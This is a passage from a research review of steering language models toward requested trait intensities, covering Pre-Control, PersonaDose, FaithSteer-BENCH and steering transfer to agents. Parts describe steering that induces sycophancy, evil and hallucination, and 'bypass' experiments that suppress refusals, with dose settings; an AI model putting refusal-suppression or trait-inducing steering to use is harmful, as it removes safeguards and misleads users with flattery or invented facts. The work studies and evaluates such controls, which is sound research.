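*Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) presents MAT-Steer, a method meant to prevent conflicts between attributes. It learns one steering vector per attribute and trains the vectors to be nearly at right angles to each other. For each token, a gate between 0 and 1 sets how much of each vector to add, and training pushes the gate towards 0 when the hidden state already resembles good examples. The gates make the method closed loop, but it has no numerical target.

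### Results on answers and code

Zhang and colleagues tested Pre-Control on two datasets. HelpSteer2 contains general answers graded on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, in that order. Code-UltraFeedback contains answers to programming tasks graded on five attributes, including style and readability. The table gives the success rate, which is the percentage of answers that match the request on all five attributes. The number in parentheses is the distance to the target, which is the sum of the five gaps. The fixed vector comes from a linear regression that predicts the reward.

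| Model and target | Unsteered | Prompting | Fixed vector | RE-Control | MAT-Steer | Pre-Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B, general 4,4,4,2,2 | (2.19) | 5.4 (2.17) | 3.8 (3.02) | 5.4 (2.16) | 5.2 (2.22) | 8.0 (2.16) |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B, general 3,3,3,2,2 | (2.76) | 2.5 (2.73) | 5.5 (2.69) | 2.3 (2.72) | 5.8 (2.57) | 6.6 (2.63) |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B, code 3,3,3,3,3 | (2.29) | 6.8 (2.21) | 12.7 (2.62) | 7.5 (2.21) | 13.6 (2.41) | 17.5 (2.08) |
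| LLaMA-3.2-3B, code 2,2,2,2,2 | (2.95) | 6.1 (2.85) | 6.8 (2.83) | 6.6 (2.78) | 16.7 (2.59) | 30.7 (1.95) |
| Phi-4-mini, general 4,4,4,2,2 | (2.46) | 5.2 (2.42) | 2.6 (3.63) | 5.7 (2.51) | 5.5 (2.46) | 8.3 (2.41) |
| Phi-4-mini, general 3,3,3,2,2 | (2.76) | 5.2 (2.67) | 4.0 (2.73) | 5.8 (2.56) | 8.7 (2.86) | 9.1 (2.46) |
| Phi-4-mini, code 3,3,3,3,3 | (1.57) | 9.5 (1.47) | 16.5 (1.55) | 17.3 (1.43) | 18.9 (1.43) | 26.2 (1.42) |
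| Phi-4-mini, code 2,2,2,2,2 | (3.65) | 2.2 (3.64) | 4.5 (3.66) | 6.9 (3.53) | 8.4 (2.89) | 22.3 (2.80) |

Pre-Control has the highest success rate in every row, but it still fails on most requests. On general answers, its lead is also small in absolute terms. HelpSteer2 has 519 test prompts, so the lead over the next-best method in the first row is at most 13 answers. The results on code are much stronger, especially when the request is for mediocre code, which puts a method that only pushes scores upward at a disadvantage.

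Zhang and colleagues report an improvement of up to 5.1 times over the best alternative. That figure matches the ratio over prompting in the fourth row, but the best alternative there was MAT-Steer, and the ratio over it is 1.8. The largest ratio over the best alternative is 2.7, in the last row. An appendix gives different success rates for Phi-4-mini on code, 24.1% and 24.8% instead of 26.2% and 22.3%, but the ranking is the same with either set.

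The distances are less encouraging than the success rates. In the first row, the average distance fell only from 2.19 to 2.16. If a hit counts as zero, the answers that still missed were about 2.35 away on average, so steering apparently moved a few answers onto the target without bringing the rest any closer.

Pre-Control's answers were also the most varied in seven of the eight rows, as measured by Self-BLEU, which is lower when answers share fewer word sequences. In the first row, its Self-BLEU was 0.56, compared with 0.63 without steering and 0.94 for prompting. But Self-BLEU can also fall because the writing has become worse, and steering to lower coherence from 4 to 3 is likely to make it somewhat worse.

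### Which answers count

Zhang and colleagues excluded every prompt whose unsteered answer already matched the request. The success rate is therefore the share of mismatched answers that steering corrected, not the chance that a user gets the requested scores. If 20 of 100 answers match without steering, and steering corrects 8% of the other 80, about 26 answers match in total, provided the system leaves the first 20 alone. To do that, it has to grade each finished unsteered answer before deciding whether to steer. If it steers every answer, some of those 20 may stop matching, which the test doesn't measure.

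Some repairs may also be luck, since a second attempt can hit the target without steering. The comparison includes no success rate for fresh, unsteered answers, so the number of lucky repairs is unknown.

Repeated attempts help. Zhang and colleagues gave the model its previous answer, asked the question again and steered the new answer. After three rounds, Pre-Control had produced nearly 80 hits on the first HelpSteer2 target. Prompting improved sharply in the second round, when the model first saw its earlier answer, and then leveled off.

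### Unusual combinations

Success also depends on how common the requested combination of scores is. The targets in the table are among the most frequent in each dataset. When Zhang and colleagues asked LLaMA for less common combinations, it succeeded in only 2.8% of answers for code scores of 2,3,3,2,3 and 1.8% for general scores of 4,4,4,3,3.

Such combinations could be impossible or just rare. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, tested this by asking models to rewrite texts. They measured reading difficulty, formality, vocabulary diversity and length with fixed formulas, so no judge model could distort the scores. They represented each text as a point with four coordinates between 0 and 1, and measured error as the distance from the rewritten text's point to the requested one.

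The error in reaching a target score has two parts: miscalibration, which is too much or too little of the requested change, and side effects, which are changes to other attributes. Suppose a text starts at 0.4 for both difficulty and formality, and the user wants difficulty at 0.7 with formality unchanged. The model produces a text that scores 0.6 on both. Difficulty is 0.1 short of the requested 0.3 increase, so miscalibration is 0.1/0.3, or 0.33. Formality moved by 0.2 and the text moved a straight-line distance of 0.28, so the side-effect score is 0.2/0.28, or 0.71. Llama-3.3-70B had a similar median side-effect score of 0.718.

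Requests that went against the usual correlations were harder to meet. Llama-3.3-70B's median error was 0.404 when reading difficulty and formality had to rise or fall together, and 0.535 when they had to move in opposite directions.

The best of four attempts by Llama-3.1-8B had a median error of 0.404, lower than the 0.429 of a single attempt by GPT-4.1. Each further doubling of the number of attempts reduced the error by at most 0.031. In a test with two attributes, fine-tuning on the error itself worked better than taking the best of 128 attempts. It reduced the average error from 0.300 to 0.119, although side effects remained. The models can therefore produce many difficult combinations of these attributes, although each is unlikely. Helpfulness and correctness may be harder to control, because a model can't always supply a correct answer.

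*Beyond Steering*, a 2025 evaluation of prompting, found that control over one concept gets much worse when the user adds a second. Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, asking three models for texts at five levels of a concept such as humor, from 0 to 4. GPT-4.1 compared the texts in pairs, and the researchers calculated the rank correlation between requested and judged levels. A correlation of 1 means the two orders match exactly.

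For humor in stories, Llama's correlation fell from 0.81 when humor was the only request to 0.36 when the prompt also specified a fixed level of persuasiveness. Gemma's fell from 0.95 to 0.81, and Qwen's only from 0.92 to 0.90. The drop was larger when clarity was combined with politeness, and Gemma's correlation for clarity in stories fell from 0.92 to 0.35. Even a perfect correlation would not show that texts hit their numerical targets. If a user asked for humor scores from 0 to 4 and the texts scored 3.0, 3.1, 3.2, 3.3 and 3.4, they would be in perfect order but miss their targets.

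### Searching for the best trade-offs

If two attributes conflict, a user may want to see the best available compromises before choosing a target. Suppose three answers score (4, 2), (3, 3) and (3, 2) for coherence and complexity. The third can be ruled out because the first is more coherent and equally complex. The first is more coherent than the second but less complex, so both remain. The answers that remain after such comparisons form the Pareto frontier.

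Zhang and colleagues start with unsteered answers and keep those that no other answer beats, which form the initial frontier. They then place new targets between neighboring points on the frontier, such as (3.5, 2.5) between the two above. Pre-Control steers an answer towards the target farthest from any known frontier point, and the result joins the frontier if no known answer beats it. They repeat this until the search budget runs out.

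For coherence and complexity on HelpSteer2, this raised the number of frontier points from 29 to 69. The hypervolume, the area of score combinations that at least one answer equals or beats, grew from 7.03 to 12.66. A conventional grid search found 45 points, with a hypervolume of 7.54, and took 3.3 hours of processor time, compared with 0.4 hours for Pre-Control. A search suits an unreliable controller because it keeps every good answer and discards those that miss the target.

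The answers can also serve as training data. A model fine-tuned on 15,000 of them reached a hypervolume of 16.81 without steering. Fine-tuning on the best of many random answers took 50,000 samples and reached 15.27.

### One reward model for training and testing

The reward model ArmoRM scores the answers used to train the value function, and its scores also determine whether a steered answer has hit its target. This is less circular than checking a probe's range with the same probe, because the value function takes hidden states as input while ArmoRM takes the finished text. Steering can therefore miss the target, and the low success rates confirm that it often does. But the test doesn't measure whether people would give the answers the same scores.

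In one of Zhang and colleagues' own examples, a user asks how to create an account in Airflow, a program for scheduling tasks. The unsteered answer scores 4,4,4,1,1, and Pre-Control reaches the requested 4,4,4,2,2 by explaining each part of the command. The reward model gave the steered answer full marks for correctness, although it combines a setup command in Airflow 2 syntax with an account command in the older Airflow 1 syntax.

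Optimizing answers for one model's score can also lower their score from another model. In Kong and colleagues' tests on Falcon-7B, a method that chose tokens by their predicted reward achieved an average reward of 4.40, compared with 3.51 for RE-Control. But GPT-4 rated that method's answers better than the reference answers only 49.6% of the time, compared with 58.0% for RE-Control's.

An improvement can appear with one judge and almost vanish with another. *Pref-CTRL* (Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi, 2026) trained RE-Control's value function on pairs of preferred and rejected answers as well as on reward scores. On questions from Reddit, Vicuna-7B's win rate rose from 66.8% to 73.5% with a Llama judge, but only from 53.5% to 53.7% with GPT-5.1 as the judge.

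*ScoreDial* (2026), which steers image generation towards requested scores, provides a more direct test by also measuring the results with an independent model. A version without part of the control system still met its targets almost perfectly according to the model that guided it, with errors of 0.008 to 0.015, but the independent model found that the images changed less than half as much as with the full system. Grading Pre-Control's answers with a second reward model, or with human raters, would show whether its success at meeting targets is also overstated.

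## Requesting a trait intensity through a measured response curve

Pre-Control predicts an unfinished answer's score with a value function and corrects the hidden state to match the requested score. A simpler approach is to measure in advance the score each strength coefficient produces, then look up the coefficient for the requested score. *Persona Dosing*, a study from September 2026, does this for traits such as humor, impoliteness and sycophancy. The user names a trait and an average intensity from 0 to 100, and a measured curve converts the request into a setting for a controller called PersonaDose. The setpoint is an average score for finished texts, and the hidden state has no target.

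### Moving a hidden state along a flow

PersonaDose builds on FLAS, a steering method that Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, trained on about 16,000 concepts described in ordinary language. Instead of a fixed vector, FLAS learns a velocity field, a function that gives a direction and a speed for every hidden state. A small network computes the velocity v from the current state h, the time t that has passed and the description c of the concept. The controller follows the velocity for a total flow time T, which serves as the strength coefficient. In practice it takes three steps, each of the form

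h ← h + (T/3)·v(h, t, c)

If the velocity were always the same vector, this would amount to adding T times that vector, as contrastive activation addition does. But a learned velocity can change at each step. Suppose the state h is a single number that starts at 0, and the velocity is 6 − h. With T = 0.75, three equal steps move h to 1.5, 2.63 and 3.47. With T = 1.5, they move it to 3, 4.5 and 5.25. Doubling T increases the total shift by only about half, so a unit of T does not correspond to a fixed shift even in the model's activations.

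The extra steps improve FLAS's score on AxBench, a benchmark that grades steered text for expressing the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. On Gemma-2-2B, with concepts absent from the training data, FLAS scored 1.015 out of 2 with three steps and 0.837 with one, while prompting scored 0.762. On the larger Gemma-2-9B, FLAS was barely ahead of prompting, at 1.113 against 1.091.

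Steering personas well required training on persona examples. In Llama-3.1-8B, a general flow could raise sycophancy only to 9.7 while keeping the text coherent, but training on persona examples increased that to 90.5. To make these examples, the researchers instructed each model to show a trait and kept answers that scored at least 50 for it. They used 150 examples for each of seven traits, plus 200 general ones. They then trained the controller to make the frozen model more likely to write such answers.

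During training, the flow time varied at random between 0.5 and 2, but the example answers stayed the same, so no training signal linked a shorter flow to a milder version of the trait. Because gradual control is a by-product, the researchers have to measure the response afterwards.

The controller is closed loop in that the shift depends on the current hidden state, but it is open loop with respect to the requested score. The flow time is fixed before the answer begins, and the controller does not measure how sycophantic the text has become during the run.

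### What a score of 60 means

The scale comes from Persona Vectors, a 2025 project by Chen, Arditi and colleagues that supplied test questions and two grading rubrics. One rubric rates how strongly an answer shows the trait, and the other rates its coherence, meaning how intelligible it is. A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, applies each rubric separately and scores the answer from 0 to 100.

The score is an average of the numbers the judge might give, weighted by their probabilities. If the judge assigns a probability of 0.5 to 70, 0.3 to 80 and 0.2 to replies that are not numbers, the score is (0.5 × 70 + 0.3 × 80)/0.8, or 73.75. This produces finer distinctions than taking only the most likely number.

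The same requested score could mean a different trait intensity under a different judge. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) compared GPT-4.1-mini, which Chen and colleagues had checked against human ratings, with gpt-oss-20b. Both judges graded the same steered answers for evil, hallucination and sycophancy, and their curves had similar shapes, which is enough to tell whether steering strengthens a trait. A numerical request also requires the judges' scores to match. If one judge graded every answer 10 points lower than the other, an answer that met a request for 60 under the first judge would score 50 under the second.

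### From measurements to a setting

The researchers split each trait's 20 questions into ten for calibration and ten for testing. They tried 13 flow times from 0 to 3, generated ten answers per calibration question at each, and averaged the trait scores. Calibration takes 1,300 answers per trait.

The measured average can dip by chance even when the flow time increases. The researchers therefore use isotonic regression to fit a curve that never falls. Where a measurement is lower than the one before it, the method replaces both with their average, and it keeps merging neighbors until no drop remains. Straight lines connect the fitted points. The measurements in this table are invented.

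| Flow time | Measured average (invented) | Fitted average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 44 | 40 |
| 1.5 | 36 | 40 |
| 2 | 70 | 70 |
| 2.5 | 76 | 76 |

The method finds a setting by reading the curve backwards, from the requested score to the flow time. A request for 20 gives a flow time of 0.5. A request for 40 falls on the flat part, where the method takes the smallest flow time, 1. A request for 60 lies two thirds of the way from 40 to 70, so the flow time is two thirds of the way from 1.5 to 2, or about 1.83. A request for 80 is above the highest fitted value, so the method marks it as unreachable instead of extrapolating. A request for 5 is also unreachable because the unsteered model already scores 8 and the flow time can't be negative.

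The fit works well for small dips but badly for the rise-and-fall curves common in activation steering. If five settings give averages of 10, 50, 90, 60 and 30, the fitted values are 10, 50, 60, 60 and 60. The method would then treat 80 as unreachable, and for a request of 60 it would choose the third setting, which produced 90. *Persona Dosing*'s procedure is therefore safe only if the calibration range ends near the peak. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) notes in its review of earlier work that some steering vectors have the opposite of the intended effect. For such a vector, the fit would flatten the whole curve to a single value.

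In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) first look for the rising part of the response curve. Their search favors a range of coefficients that includes zero, produces close to the lowest and highest scores at its ends, and has a steep slope between them. They then rescale this range to run from −1 to 1. For one steering vector, which affects power-seeking, the useful coefficients ran from about −0.6 to 0.5, so when a user asks for 1, the coefficient applied is 0.5. Rescaling makes the sliders for different traits easier to use, but a setting of 1 is only the maximum effect of a given vector, which may be a score of 90 for one trait and 50 for another.

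They also offer a version that sets the feature strength instead of adding to it, with −1 at the average of the negative examples and 1 at the average of the positive ones. Activation-LQR's λ has no such fixed endpoints. Setting the strength steered about as well as adding to it, so its advantage is that users can interpret the number more easily.

Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, also calibrate a range of coefficients. Their upper limit is the setting that maximizes the trait score without raising perplexity by 50% or lowering benchmark scores by 25%. The user moves a slider within that range and observes the result. The method measures a response curve but does not invert it, so the user cannot request a specific score, such as 3.5 on the five-point scale.

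### Range, calibration and consistency

*Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2024) introduced criteria for evaluating such systems. It tested ten levels each of anger, happiness, formality, understandability and conciseness, and measured the range of intensities a method could produce. It assessed calibration by comparing the average intensity at each level with an evenly spaced ideal, and consistency by taking the standard deviation among answers to different questions at the same level. It also measured relevance, which is whether the text still answered the question.

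No absolute scale of anger existed, so GPT-4 compared texts in pairs and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, as in chess. If one text is rated 100 points above another, GPT-4 should pick it as the angrier one 64% of the time. The researchers measured conciseness by counting words.

Zhou and colleagues also calibrated before testing, by trying 20 candidate prompts or steering strengths on separate questions and keeping the sequence that best balanced the measures. Prompting worked about as well as steering, or somewhat better. In the 7B Llama model, the calibration error for happiness was 0.42 with prompts and 1.52 with steering. But the best wording differed between models. When they chose GPT-4's prompts using other models' results, its calibration error for understandability rose from 0.69 to 2.30.

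*FATE-5* (2026) draws a similar distinction for the Big Five personality traits. It asks for profiles on a scale from 0 to 100 and recovers the scores with questionnaires. It uses the correlation between requested and recovered scores to test whether control goes in the right direction, and the size of the error to test calibration.

### How closely the averages match

*Persona Dosing* tested requested intensities of 20, 40, 60 and 80 for each of seven traits, for a total of 28 requests per model. The traits were evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, optimistic, impolite, humorous and apathetic. The targeting error is the absolute difference between the requested intensity and the average intensity over 100 answers, ten for each of the ten test questions.

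| Model | Reachable requests | Average error, reachable requests | Reachable with coherence of at least 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22 of 28 | 6.1 | 19 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20 of 28 | 6.2 | 20 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 14 of 28 | 4.7 | 13 |

An average error of about 6 is small compared with the 20 points between neighboring requests, but it leaves out every request the method declined. Gemma has the smallest error but can serve only half the requests, so its low error doesn't show that it is easier to control than Llama.

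For sycophancy, for example, the same request leads to different settings in different models. Each cell gives the average score on the test questions, with the flow time in parentheses.

| Requested sycophancy | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.3 (0.21) | 12.9 (0.40) | unreachable |
| 40 | 27.6 (0.38) | 37.1 (1.11) | 33.0 (0.30) |
| 60 | 65.4 (0.54) | 56.3 (1.49) | 58.0 (0.85) |
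| 80 | 80.8 (0.74) | 80.5 (2.20) | 82.9 (1.27) |

Qwen's series rises in fairly even steps and misses its targets by 3.6 points on average. A flow time of 0.74, which makes Llama highly sycophantic, would put Qwen between its first two levels.

Low requests were the least accurate in Llama, with an average error of 10.2 points for requests of 20, compared with 3.0 for requests of 80. Four of the six traits that could be set to 20 came out between 9 and 11, about half the requested amount. The straight lines between calibration points may be responsible. If a trait stays near zero at first and then rises steeply, a straight line overestimates the score in between, so the method gives too short a flow time. Adding calibration points in the steep part would test this explanation.

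In Llama, a request for hallucination at 20 produced 38.3 with a flow time of only 0.12, probably because the test questions led the model to invent more than the calibration questions did. In Qwen, requests for hallucination at 60 and 80 produced 55.6 and 61.3, which are hardly distinguishable.

A target can be unreachable because the model shows too much of the trait without steering or because steering can't produce enough of it. Optimism had only one reachable target in each model, and hallucination had none in Gemma. Gemma's hallucination score could reach 94.8 with steering, so its unsteered score on the calibration questions was presumably already above 80.

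Zeng and colleagues tested 53 traits with added vectors to see how common these limits are. They called a trait natural if its unsteered score was at least 70 and steering raised it by no more than 10 points. In Qwen3-8B, 24 traits were natural, including all nine related to working as an agent, such as resourcefulness. Another 28 had room to grow and responded to steering, and one fit neither group. A controller that can only strengthen traits is of almost no use for the natural ones, and making the assistant only moderately resourceful would require steering in the opposite direction.

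### Coherence on new questions

Requests for intermediate intensities mostly left the text coherent. The average coherence score was 82.7 in Llama, 87.2 in Qwen and 84.3 in Gemma. All four reachable requests that fell below 75 were for strong traits: humor at 80 in Llama and Gemma, and impoliteness at 80 and apathy at 60 in Llama. The calibration curve includes only the trait score, so users can't identify these cases from it.

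In a separate test, the researchers used the calibration questions to find the strongest setting that kept coherence at 75 or above for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. On the test questions, coherence stayed above 75 for all three traits in Gemma, two in Qwen and one in Llama. Some drop below the limit is expected, because the strongest passing setting leaves coherence close to 75, and slightly harder questions can push it lower.

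At these settings, PersonaDose produced much stronger traits than contrastive activation addition did. Its average trait score was 75.6 in Llama, 80.3 in Qwen and 84.8 in Gemma, compared with 43.5, 63.3 and 68.0 for contrastive activation addition. Much of the advantage in Qwen comes from the evil trait, which contrastive activation addition could raise only to 3.3 in coherent text, while PersonaDose reached 71.5. Contrastive activation addition did better on some traits, including hallucination in Qwen, where it reached 98.7 and PersonaDose reached 88.1.

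The response curve also works for added vectors. After further training of the Qwen controller, the researchers calibrated PersonaDose and contrastive activation addition in the same way and tested both on 12 requests. PersonaDose could serve 11, with an average error of 6.2, and contrastive activation addition nine, with an error of 8.2. The errors are not directly comparable because they cover different sets of requests. On 17 requests that both methods could serve in Llama, three other judge models rated PersonaDose's text 12 to 16 points more coherent, but their ratings showed no reliable difference in accuracy. The learned flow therefore seems to extend the range of usable settings, while the accuracy seems to come mainly from measuring the curve.

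Separate curves may not be enough when a user requests two traits at once. Ogasawara and colleagues tried to reduce sycophancy and increase warmth in the same model. Adding the two vectors lowered the warmth score from 61.5 to 30.0 because the directions overlap. They then changed coordinates so that moving along one direction left the other's coordinate unchanged. With this change, the warmth score was 43.0 at the same level of sycophancy, still below the original 61.5.

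### An average is not a promise about one answer

Unlike Pre-Control's squared error, the targeting error in *Persona Dosing* doesn't penalize answers that scatter around the target if their average is right. *Persona Dosing* also doesn't report the spread of individual scores, so it measures range and calibration but not the consistency that Zhou and colleagues measured in 2024.

Its examples show how far individual answers can be from the requested intensity. Each column gives the answers to one question at the four requested intensities. The Qwen and Llama answers come from controllers with further training.

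| Request | Qwen, sycophancy | Llama, sycophancy | Llama, hallucination | Gemma, humor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0 | 14.6 | 0.7 | 19.2 |
| 40 | 26.6 | 83.4 | 0.0 | 83.8 |
| 60 | 78.4 | 85.9 | 29.7 | 69.4 |
| 80 | 84.0 | 84.3 | 99.8 | 88.3 |

In the Qwen example, the user's question suggests that modern architecture lacks the charm of older styles. At a requested intensity of 20, the response describes the question as "a nuanced one", and at 80 it includes "I couldn't agree with you more". In the Llama hallucination column, the user asks about a painting that Leonardo da Vinci never made. The response is a correct denial at 20 and 40, but at 80 it describes the painting's materials and dimensions. The response at 80 has a coherence score of 89.9 because the rubric measures intelligibility, not truth.

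The researchers chose these examples for readability, so they don't show how often large misses occur. Hallucination is probably prone to large misses, because an answer either accepts the false premise or rejects it. An average is enough for an experiment that compares groups of answers at several levels of sycophancy, but it is a weak basis for a product meant to give one user a mildly humorous reply.

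### Measuring again after an update

A response curve applies only to the controller and model it was measured on. When the researchers trained the Qwen controller for longer, the average evil score at the strongest coherent setting rose from 61.6 to 94.2, and the flow time needed for a sycophancy score of 60 fell from 1.49 to 0.87. They did not test a flow time of 1.49 with the new controller, but 1.18 produced a sycophancy score of 80.6, so 1.49 would probably produce a score well over 80 instead of 60.

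With a new curve, requests for sycophancy levels of 20, 40, 60 and 80 produced levels of 13.4, 31.4, 60.4 and 80.6. Recalibration took 390 answers per trait and no further training. It restored the accuracy of the scale but couldn't undo side effects of the update. In Llama, further training raised the average strength of the three traits from 57.2 to 75.1, and coherence at the chosen settings fell from 79.2 to 74.1.

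### Searching for a decision threshold

A researcher who needs only one target can search for its coefficient directly. Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* to give simulated people a chosen attitude to risk. Llama-3.3-70B chose between a guaranteed 50 tokens of play money and a 50% chance of a larger reward. The target was the switching point, the reward at which half the simulated people take the gamble. If 40% take it at a reward of 90 and 60% at a reward of 100, the switching point is 95.

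Without steering, the model's switching point was about 125. Someone who cares only about the average payoff would switch at 100, so the model was more cautious than that. Prompts gave poor control over the switching point. Describing the simulated person as "barely risky" had no effect, while "slightly risky" moved it to between 20 and 25.

Fan and colleagues steered by adding a multiple of a probe's direction at one layer. They first tried widely spaced coefficients to find two whose switching points lay on either side of the target. They then narrowed the interval with a binary search, like the one *Steer Like the LLM* uses for coherence, until the switching point was close enough to the target. Across targets from about 30 to 200 tokens, the average error was about 2 tokens.

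This is more accurate than PersonaDose, but the test was easier. The search stops only when the measured result is near the target, which partly guarantees a small error. Fan and colleagues also kept the wording of the lottery the same and reused each simulated person's random seed when they repeated a trial. PersonaDose was tested on questions that weren't used for calibration. A comparable test of Fan and colleagues' method would need new wordings and new seeds.

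A search also has to start again for each new target, although saved trials can shorten it. A single response curve covers every target in its range. Both methods set a property of a group. A switching point of 80 means that half the simulated people gamble at 80, but it does not specify which ones.

Creativity was harder to set than risk. GPT-5 graded lists of uses for a brick on a scale from 1 to 10. Requests for 3 produced an average of about 4.0 and requests for 9 about 8.2, a narrower range than requested. Fan and colleagues suggest that creativity combines several abilities, such as originality and elaboration, that a single direction can't fully capture. GPT-5 had also graded the examples used to train the creativity probe, so even this partial control may depend on how GPT-5 grades creativity.

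## Tests of whether steering holds when conditions change

The calibration tests described so far change little apart from the question. In use, the instructions, answer formats, languages and tools also change, and nobody searches for a new coefficient each time. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) imitates this by choosing one strength coefficient per model and method and keeping it while the conditions change.

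### One setting under several stresses

The benchmark covers eight behaviors, including refusal, hallucination and power-seeking. Each question has two possible answers, and the score is the average probability of the answer that shows the target behavior. All four methods add a fixed vector at one layer. Two are contrastive activation addition and a version of Inference-Time Intervention that steers the whole hidden state along a probe's direction. The other two use the directions along which activations vary most.

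Ding and colleagues tried a range of coefficients on separate calibration questions, took a fixed quantile of each coefficient's scores across several datasets, and kept the coefficient with the best result. This gave a coefficient of 1 for contrastive activation addition in every model. For the other methods it gave 20, except in Gemma-7B, where it gave 2.

The next tests change the prompt. One assigns the model a role in an evaluation by a governance body. Another imposes a stance, such as never coordinating with other AI systems. Others relabel the options from A and B to 1 and 2, translate the question into Chinese, or encode it in Base64, which turns text into an unreadable string of letters and digits. The table gives scores for refusal, where CAA is contrastive activation addition and ITI is Inference-Time Intervention.

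| Model and method | Unsteered | Steered | Role | Stance | New labels | Base64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, CAA | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Llama-2-7B, ITI | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Llama-2-13B, CAA | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| Llama-2-13B, ITI | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CAA | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
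| Qwen2.5-7B, ITI | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Gemma-7B, CAA | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Gemma-7B, ITI | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.46 |

All eight combinations of method and model fail the benchmark's unstressed control test, which requires, among other things, a score of at least 0.70 and a gain of at least 0.15. Contrastive activation addition preserves general ability in all four models, while Inference-Time Intervention doesn't preserve it in any of them. Only contrastive activation addition in Gemma-7B passes the stress test, which requires a method's worst score under stress to be at least 80% of its unstressed score.

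That pass is not evidence of robust steering. A model that guesses between two answers scores 0.5, so any method with an unstressed score of 0.625 or less can pass by guessing. Gemma's score fell from 0.58 to 0.48, which kept 83% of the score but lost most of its gain of 0.16. The Base64 test, which decides most of the verdicts, is also doubtful. All its scores lie between 0.46 and 0.51, probably because these models couldn't decode the questions.

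The other stresses are more informative. With the stance prompt, steered Llama-2-7B refused less than the unsteered model on ordinary prompts. The role prompt raised refusal in Llama-2-13B by more than steering had. But Ding and colleagues don't give the unsteered model's scores under the same stresses, so readers can't separate a prompt's own effect from a change in the effect of steering. Their hallucination results for Llama-2-7B also need checking, because they are identical to the corrigibility results.

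When Ding and colleagues recalculated the refusal vectors from a tenth of the data, the scores for contrastive activation addition changed only slightly, by at most 0.03.

### Variation between inputs

Individual questions respond differently to steering, and average scores obscure these differences. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) were the first to measure them, in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They applied contrastive activation addition to Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat on 40 datasets, with coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5. For each question, they plotted the model's preference for the target answer against the coefficient and took the slope of the best-fitting line. A negative slope means steering has the opposite of its intended effect on that question.

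Every dataset had some questions with a negative slope, and in several, almost half of the questions had one. The average slope can still be good. If half of the questions have a slope of 3 and the other half a slope of −1, the average is 1, even though steering backfires on half of them.

Part of the variation came from the answer format. In some datasets steering worked better when the target answer was "B", and in others it worked better when the target was "A". The examples used to compute the steering vector were already balanced between the two, so rebalancing them can't remove this bias.

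Vectors that worked well with the original prompts mostly also worked when an instruction encouraged or discouraged the behavior. The rank correlation between performance with the original prompts and with the added instructions was 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. Transfer was somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews these results and adds that vectors transfer best when the model already shows the target behavior. However, users usually want to steer toward behavior that the model doesn't already show.

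### From chat to agents

Developers usually tune steering on single chat messages but may then use the model as an agent, which calls tools over several turns to complete a task. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, July 2026) compared the two settings with about 200 test items per experiment. The agents repeatedly reasoned, called dummy tools and read the results. Steering suppressed refusals in the "bypass" experiments and was meant to produce the target behavior in the "induce" experiments.

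Pinto used the dose-response curve from pharmacology, treating the strength coefficient as the dose. Each curve had to include at least five doses over at least a fourfold range. Pinto fitted an S-shaped curve to the results and read off its midpoint, the dose that produces half the full effect.

| Model and experiment | Midpoint in chat | Midpoint as agent | Agent ÷ chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, induce | 4.84 | 5.85 | 1.21 |
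| Qwen2.5-3B, induce | 17.8 | 17.5 | 0.99 |
| OLMo-2-7B, bypass | 17.9 | 12.4 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, induce | 33.0 | 20.6 | 0.63 |
| Gemma-3-12B, induce | 2,320 | 1,434 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, bypass | 17.0 | 6.2 | 0.36 |

A coefficient tuned in chat would thus be too strong for most of these agents and too weak for Llama. The increase in Llama is the least certain of the shifts, since its confidence interval includes zero under a stricter rule for including doses.

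Earlier work summarized transfer with one ratio, the effect of steering in the agent divided by its effect in chat at the same dose. This ratio can't tell whether the agent needs a larger dose or has a lower maximum effect. Suppose the effect follows the simple curve

effect = maximum × dose / (dose + midpoint)

and that in chat the maximum is 100 and the midpoint is 10. One agent has the same maximum but a midpoint of 30. Another has the same midpoint but a maximum of 50.

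| Dose | Chat | Agent with midpoint 30 | Agent with maximum 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 90 | 90 | 75 | 45 |

At a dose of 10, both agents have a ratio of 0.5. Raising the dose to 90 increases the ratio to 0.83 for the agent with the later midpoint. For the agent with the lower maximum, the ratio stays at 0.5, and no dose can produce an effect above 50.

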